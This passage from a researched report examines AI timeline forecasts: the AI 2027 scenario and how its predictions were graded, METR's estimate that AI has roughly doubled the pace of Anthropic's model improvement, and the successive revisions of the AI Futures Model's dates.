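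The AI 2027 team kept the superexponential curve and now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and only a superexponential curve can reach that in finite time. In reply to the nanosecond objection, the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the superexponential curve, where doublings take longer.

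That deals with the nanosecond case, but the problem remains for realistic numbers. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, which puts their dates 28 months apart on the exponential curve but only 8 months apart on the superexponential one. Someone who accepts the superexponential curve will get a date in 2027 or 2028 almost regardless of what they think a superhuman coder must be able to do. The result depends mainly on the 10% figure, which the authors chose with little evidence. At 5%, Lifland's date would move from April 2028 to June 2029.

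The errors weaken the claim that a model supported the scenario more than they weaken the scenario itself. Lifland estimates that the timelines model took about 5% as much work as the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph. They used the model largely to check that 2027 was not absurd, and after the corrections it still gave that year a substantial probability. They argue that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but many readers thought the date came from the charts.

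### Grading the predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first nine months of the story with reality. It estimates a pace of progress for each number in the scenario. At 100%, events move as fast as in the story, and at 50% they take a year to cover six months of it. It puts the overall pace at about 65%.

That figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. They combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They sensibly prefer the lower figure because they are much less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much there will be.

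The scenario's financial forecasts were roughly right. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, although its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The coding forecasts had mixed results. The scenario predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that titotal had criticized.

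*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from October 2025, had been more favorable, finding the August predictions late "by weeks, not months". It counted a SWE-bench score of 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached using many parallel attempts, and for computer use it substituted a revised version of the test named in the scenario. A commenter objected to both choices and calculated that progress was at least a third slower than predicted.

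Research speed-up was the worst miss, scoring 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and the authors came to believe that AI's help at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. In comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project argued that the grade may be unfairly harsh, since AI's help did grow over the year. But everything that happens in the scenario's 2027 depends on the speed-up, so an error in its level matters more than an error in revenue.

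The authors judged most of the story's unnumbered details to be on pace. Agents were impressive but unreliable, coding tools spread quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk levels for biological weapons. The race was closer than the authors had imagined, with the leading American company at most two months ahead. In April 2026 FutureSearch found further parallels. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to it. FutureSearch moved its own median from 2032 to 2031, but still thought superhuman coders unlikely by March 2027. Parallels are easy to find in a long story once the events are known, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't count how many details were right. For example, it treated the Pentagon's blacklisting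 of Anthropic as a match, though in the scenario the leading company and the government grow closer.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power in late 2025. Revenue was further ahead of the forecast than before. The project thought that the chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had held up very well, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. It saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI companies, although Chinese models were about as far behind as predicted. The largest numerical error concerned how important the public considers AI. The survey the project had chosen to track this showed no rise.

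A typical simulation at the scenario's speed had AI succeeding 80% of the time at tasks that take people about three work weeks by the end of 2026. METR's November results suggest that AI succeeds only 50% of the time at tasks of about one work week. METR has changed its tasks since, so the comparison is rough, but time horizons that were on schedule a year ago are now clearly behind. Their growth has not slowed, but the simulated curve gets steeper every month.

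### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a forecast, the authors stretch the story. They take the time from publication to an event in the scenario, divide it by the pace, and count forward again from April 2025:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

The takeoff occupies the whole of 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At a pace of 0.65 these become 32 and 51 months, which is the range of late 2027 to mid-2029 that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave in February. The later estimates bring it forward:

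| Pace | Takeoff begins (scenario: January 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.70 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | May 2028 |

The choice of average therefore shifts the predicted start of the takeoff by up to 11 months. The lowest of the February figures, 58%, puts it in April 2028, and the highest, 84%, in May 2027. The formula also assumes that the pace will stay the same, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for that, their estimate was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

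Another reason to be careful with the right-hand column is that all the graded predictions come from the part of the scenario where AI 2027 mostly extends trends. Success on those predictions is evidence about when automated coding will arrive, but hardly any evidence about whether AI can then go from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, or in 14 months at 0.65 times the scenario's pace.

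Kokotajlo had tried this way of forecasting once before, in "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 essay that went through the coming years one at a time. More than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step before answering, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He and his co-authors say the essay also got many things wrong. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the period. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay appeared.

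The essay is good evidence that a detailed story can get the broad direction of AI right for several years. It is weaker evidence of unusual foresight, because nobody recorded what other well-informed people expected in 2021, and some might have written something similar. It also doesn't test whether the method works for a takeoff, because it stops at 2026. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but, in his own words, "chickened out".

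## METR's measurement of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

The AI 2027 scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, the prediction that did worst in 2025. That prediction was based on little evidence, because only a few companies had the relevant data. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, let METR examine its internal records. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, is the main source for the AI Futures Project's new dates. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

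### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the information it could see, which includes benchmark scores, training compute in many areas, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to share data in a few cases.

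The most valuable scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that without their scores, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

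In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz infers from this that the real case is stronger than the published one. METR, however, says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

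### Twice the slope

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models from different years. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and gives a current slope of about 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. In round numbers, a gain of 30 points used to take Anthropic two years and now takes one. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the past year contained 18 months of progress at the old pace, and at the top it contained 34.

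Index points don't translate directly into abilities, but when the index rises in a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially, so doubling the slope halves the doubling time. If a company's time horizon had been doubling every eight months, it would now double every four, growing 8-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold.

The doubled slope, which METR calls an acceleration, shows only a higher speed. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour and stays there would produce the same kind of graph. The slope doesn't show whether faster research leads to still faster research.

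Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Even 1.7 was more than many people had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up either.

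The range of 1.3 to 3 that often appears beside the 1.9 is a staff opinion, not a confidence interval. In METR's summary, most of the staff on the project judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and say that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Their judgment draws on the hidden evidence as well as the index. The confidence interval covers only the scatter of scores around the fitted lines. It doesn't account for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing, or that two straight lines are the wrong shape to fit.

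### Where to bend the line

Any claim that a slope has changed depends on where the first line ends and what comes after it. In its own study of whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI tried seven kinds of trend, including a single straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic and an exponential. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried.

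The alternative that matters most to a forecaster is a one-off jump. Suppose a company's score normally rises by 15 points a year, but one year it gains an extra 15 because the company trains a much larger model. The score rises by 30 points that year, just as it would if the slope had doubled. The next year, it rises by 15 if there was only a jump and by 30 if the slope doubled.

Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models, during this period. When dprkay allowed for a jump at that point, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the old one. When dprkay started the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, the ratio was 1.69. So a jump can explain part of the doubling but probably not all of it. These fits use very few data points, and dprkay suspects that two of the internal scores belong to other versions of models already on the graph.

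The ratio also depends on the old slope. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent doubling is not real. For example, if the old slope had really been 20 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.45.

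Finally, the index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. But METR also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR did not test whether the doubling applies to work such as choosing which research ideas to pursue.

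### What is driving it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, and the old slope reflects that growth, so compute could have steepened the slope only by starting to grow faster. METR ruled this out using Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training.

That leaves better methods. METR suggests they came so quickly largely because of AI, which it says accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) called this figure an estimate, but METR calls it a guess. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, an 80% share means it would be about 1.2 without AI. Applying the same share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a pace of 1.24 to 2.6 from AI alone.

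METR's guess about AI's contribution is much less certain than the slope. Anyone with the scores can calculate the slope, but to attribute it to AI, METR has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and no version of Anthropic without AI exists for comparison. The timing makes this harder because the speed-up began in late 2025, when models were weaker, and METR believes other causes played a large part at that stage. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but, in METR's view, can't account for how long it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for this view.

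Anthropic's researchers don't all agree on the explanation. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 of them, and two mention hiring. One calls it the biggest factor, and the other calls it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favours a factor other than AI, but Anthropic blacked out the name of that factor.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a rival cause that outsiders can examine. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist points out that this was really a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show nothing similar in 2024, but they show a break of about the same size in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same method a year or more later.

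This weakens the argument from persistence, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and coding agents in 2024 were not good enough to have caused it. METR has seen far more evidence than nostalgebraist, and it lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason it may be overestimating the speed-up.

Future scores could help separate the two explanations. If AI is the main cause, Anthropic's slope should keep getting steeper as its models improve, whereas if the cause is a late benefit from reasoning training, the slope should stay constant or fall back. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. dprkay tentatively suggests that the speed-up was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Both observations favour AI as the cause, but they are weak evidence so far because there are so few models.

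### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In interviews and informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

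METR's 2025 randomized trial showed that impressions of how much time AI saves can be badly wrong. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually lengthened it by 19%. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

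The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows developers down now. In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept tasks out of the experiment if they wanted to use AI for them, so the results probably understated the benefit.

The trial also doesn't provide a correction for the 12. The developers in it overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all.

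Surveys with more careful questions produce lower numbers. In METR's usage survey (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 1.3 estimate covers the same months in which the trial measured a slowdown, though the trial studied different people and measured speed instead of value. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. In a separate review in May 2026, METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

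Counting code doesn't rely on self-assessment, but it has other problems. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, but others at METR disagree.

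Still, a gain of around 12 may not be absurd. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better methods. If each contributes 1 unit a year, the total is 2. To reach 4 with compute growing as before, methods have to contribute 3. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
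- Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model, the output of new methods is proportional to *L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5, where *L* is researchers' work and *E* is compute for experiments. If *E* doesn't speed up, *L* has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement grows with time, to perhaps 10 by now.

Cotra finds the match with the self-reports surprisingly good. However, the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match can't prove that it did. The answer also depends heavily on the exponent. Tripling the output of new methods takes about 39 times as much work with an exponent of 0.3, 9 times with 0.5 and about 5 times with 0.7. Because the model could fit any of these figures, it offers little support for 12.

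### Sales as a cross-check

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, though one might expect sales to grow faster if its models were improving twice as fast. Earlier in the year, revenue had seemed to support the case for acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

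Much of that rise came from a change in the mix of companies. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 5 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

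The later slowdown is equally weak evidence against METR's finding. The unreleased models that raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 were not yet earning revenue. Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company has for serving customers and on prices, which Todd expects competition from open models to keep below the value of the work. A long slowdown while released models kept improving would cast doubt on forecasts that fast progress will soon change the economy, but it would be weaker evidence about the speed of research inside the company.

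### Anthropic's response and its own threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR on the day of publication in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to tell by how much. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

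The reason for secrecy is plausible, but Anthropic's previous public account had left out important doubts. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall.

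The factor of 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for adding safety measures as its models become more capable. In Cotra's summary of the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

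Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. But the announcement adds little independent support to METR's figure of 1.9, because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, even if it hasn't measured one.

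## The AI Futures Model and its revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

Before METR published its estimate on 5 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had a model that predicted how much AI would be speeding up research by that month. Even with the most aggressive forecaster's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues disclosed this on 10 November, in the same post in which they moved their forecast for the automation of AI research into 2027.

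### What the model simulates

The AI Futures Project released the model on 31 December 2025 to replace the one behind AI 2027. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the introductory post by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, describes a simulation of a leading AI company. The main inputs are the company's computing power and human staff in each year. People and AI agents write code and run experiments, which lead to better algorithms. The model adjusts training compute for these improvements to get effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is. As the AI becomes more capable, it does more of the research.

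In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI takes over coding. The original version of the model estimates when this stage will end by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a length at which the forecaster thinks a company could do without human programmers. Growth in computing power and staff will probably slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment, which would flatten the trend. AI's help with research would steepen it, as would any tendency for each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the last.

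The second stage automates research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human. A company with an Automated Coder can write experiments very quickly but still has to wait for its computers to run them, so better coding helps less and less. The stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when it finishes automating coding, or if its taste improves fast.

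The last stage is the takeoff to superintelligence. The model counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some simulated takeoffs last months, and others stall until the company gets more computing power.

Forecasters enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws from those ranges to produce many possible futures. The project says that only some of the values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It also says that the step from research ability to general ability, which is needed to date TED-AI, is very rough.

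### Why the first dates were so late

With Lifland's median settings, the AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the five years to these changes:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | about 1 year |
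| Research needs computing power for experiments, not only labour | about 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of those five years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old settings implied. Nearly all the rest came from the authors reconsidering how research works.

The biggest change corrected two faults. In the old model, if AI doubled the research effort, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even though good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI's help also grew too quickly in the early years, partly because of the bug found after titotal's critique. The authors also chose a more pessimistic curve for the new model.

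The December model predicted little speed-up from AI that could not yet do all the coding, but METR later reported a large speed-up while people still did much of the research. The model's correction for diminishing returns was sound, but if METR is right, the pessimistic curve now looks like a mistake.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess how long an AI's horizon must be before a company could dismiss its programmers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median guess was three years at 80% reliability, though he wondered whether a month might be enough or a hundred years might be needed. The shape of the trend affected his forecast even more, since replacing his superexponential curve with a plain exponential one moved his date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

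In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other anchors, which are trends used to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It most trusts coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters think they can guess the necessary uplift more accurately than the necessary time horizon, and they expect uplift to grow more nearly exponentially. The advantage of time horizons is that they are measured regularly.

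The other new anchor is revenue. The annualized revenue of the leading AI company has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August the project put the index at 161 and rising by 15 points a year, which would mean revenue growing tenfold each year. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used 5- to 7-fold a year instead. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. At sixfold growth a year, raising that guess tenfold delays the forecast date by 15 months. Revenue can also rise without the AI getting better at coding, if the company uses more of its computers to serve customers or raises its margins.

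Naam names the AI Futures Project among the forecasters misled by benchmark charts. Naam has the strongest case against the time-horizon anchor, since AI's horizons are much shorter on real work inside companies than on METR's tasks. Uplift at least concerns real work, but nobody has measured it well.

### Working the uplift method

The project also published a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, and assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

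months to Automated Coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were 2x, 20x and 5 months. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The other rows of the table use different inputs.

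| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Both of these changes | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

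The forecast depends little on the required uplift, which supports the project's reason for preferring this method. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, delays the forecast by less than four months. But the forecast depends heavily on the present uplift, and Kokotajlo considered all the values in the table. METR's follow-up trial of AI coding tools found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, probably an underestimate. Answers to an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4x. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo settled on 2x, treating 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

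The doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys too. Employees reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, so the project assigned it the later date at which a model on that trend would have been as capable. This adjustment lengthens the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

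The project argues that employees' exaggeration does not bias this estimate unless it grows from one survey to the next. That is true if they inflate the gain by a constant percentage, but the two surveys are not very comparable. The 1.25x is the median answer from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey. The result is also sensitive to the starting gain because that gain is small. If the first group had said 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the same calculation would give a doubling time of almost five months.

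A commenter on the August post raised a more basic problem, asking how any speed-up of human programmers could show that a company would be willing to fire them. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, uplift would be 20x, Kokotajlo's threshold, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so at some level of ability AI can do all of them. The authors consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because people would then always do some important tasks better. They are probably right about the long run, but AI could take much longer to master the last few tasks than the trend implies.

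Anyone with a good measure of uplift could check this forecast well before 2028. By Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift should reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November.

### How the dates moved

These are the medians the forecasters gave, except where the table shows a probability:

| Milestone and forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
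| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | slightly earlier | |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | slightly earlier | |
| Automated Coder, Halstead | | | 60% by January 2030 | |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | | | around the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland | | | about 2030 | 2027 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | end of 2030 | about mid-2029 | slightly earlier | 35–65% before 2028 |
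| TED-AI, Lifland | early 2035 | about mid-2033 | slightly earlier | 35–65% before 2028 |

The April dates for TED-AI follow from the project's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half closer. In November, 35–65% was the range across all the forecasters. Lifland's first date for the Automated Coder is uncertain by a few months because the April post gives it as early 2032.

In November the headline milestone changed from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to reach, so comparing the headline dates understates how much earlier Kokotajlo's forecast became. In April, he expected AI to take over coding in mid-2028. By November, he expected it to take over all of AI research in 2027.

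It was also unclear whether the December and April dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. In August the project made its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, which may explain some of the apparent change in the dates since spring.

**April 2026.** The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's time horizons. METR had released its revised task set, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both are still longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for models since 2024. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached more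 than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were repeating their predictions of early automation, in private as well as in public.

Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, solely because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, which is up to about a third of his total shift.

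The dates hardly moved in August 2026, although the project had rebuilt much of the method. Kokotajlo started from the model's date for the Automated Coder and moved it one month earlier, because the pace of events compared with AI 2027 pointed to mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, publishing forecasts for the first time, mentioned early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

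**November 2026.** The reason was mainly METR's report.

### What the forecasters did with METR's number

From METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. From there they estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
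| Extend the uplift that employees report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

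Two of the simple methods each give two dates. The research taste date depends on whether the forecaster allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Uplift per index point gives December if the forecaster trusts employees' reports of uplift over the past year, and July if the forecaster assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Davidson's result holds only if better software can keep speeding up AI progress without more computing power.

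The straight line for research taste, the curve for uplift and the figures on automation all ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, which makes their forecasts later. But the uplift curve starts from employees' own reports, in which they probably exaggerate the uplift, and it still produces the latest date in the table.

The earliest date deserves the least trust. To get it, the forecasters ran the old model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up of 1.7 or more. The remaining runs have unusual combinations of inputs, and their behaviour after November depends on how the forecasters set the extremes of their input ranges, where they had the least data. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved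 later, because matching both figures rules out many of the runs with the steepest growth.

Filtering also assumes that METR's number is exact. At the low end of METR's range, where AI's contribution is only about 1.24, the filter would keep much slower runs. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that something in the model must be wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion about what. Because the model failed this test so badly, its forecasts for the following months are weak evidence, even when limited to the runs that passed.

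The forecast for TED-AI depends more on the model than the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher does, because simple extrapolations stop where AI takes over research, and METR measured hardly anything that bears on the step between the two. A forecaster who gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 35% chance, implies that if the first arrives by then, the second has a 58% chance of doing so too. If the forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance instead, the 58% rises to 83%.

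### Responsiveness or noise

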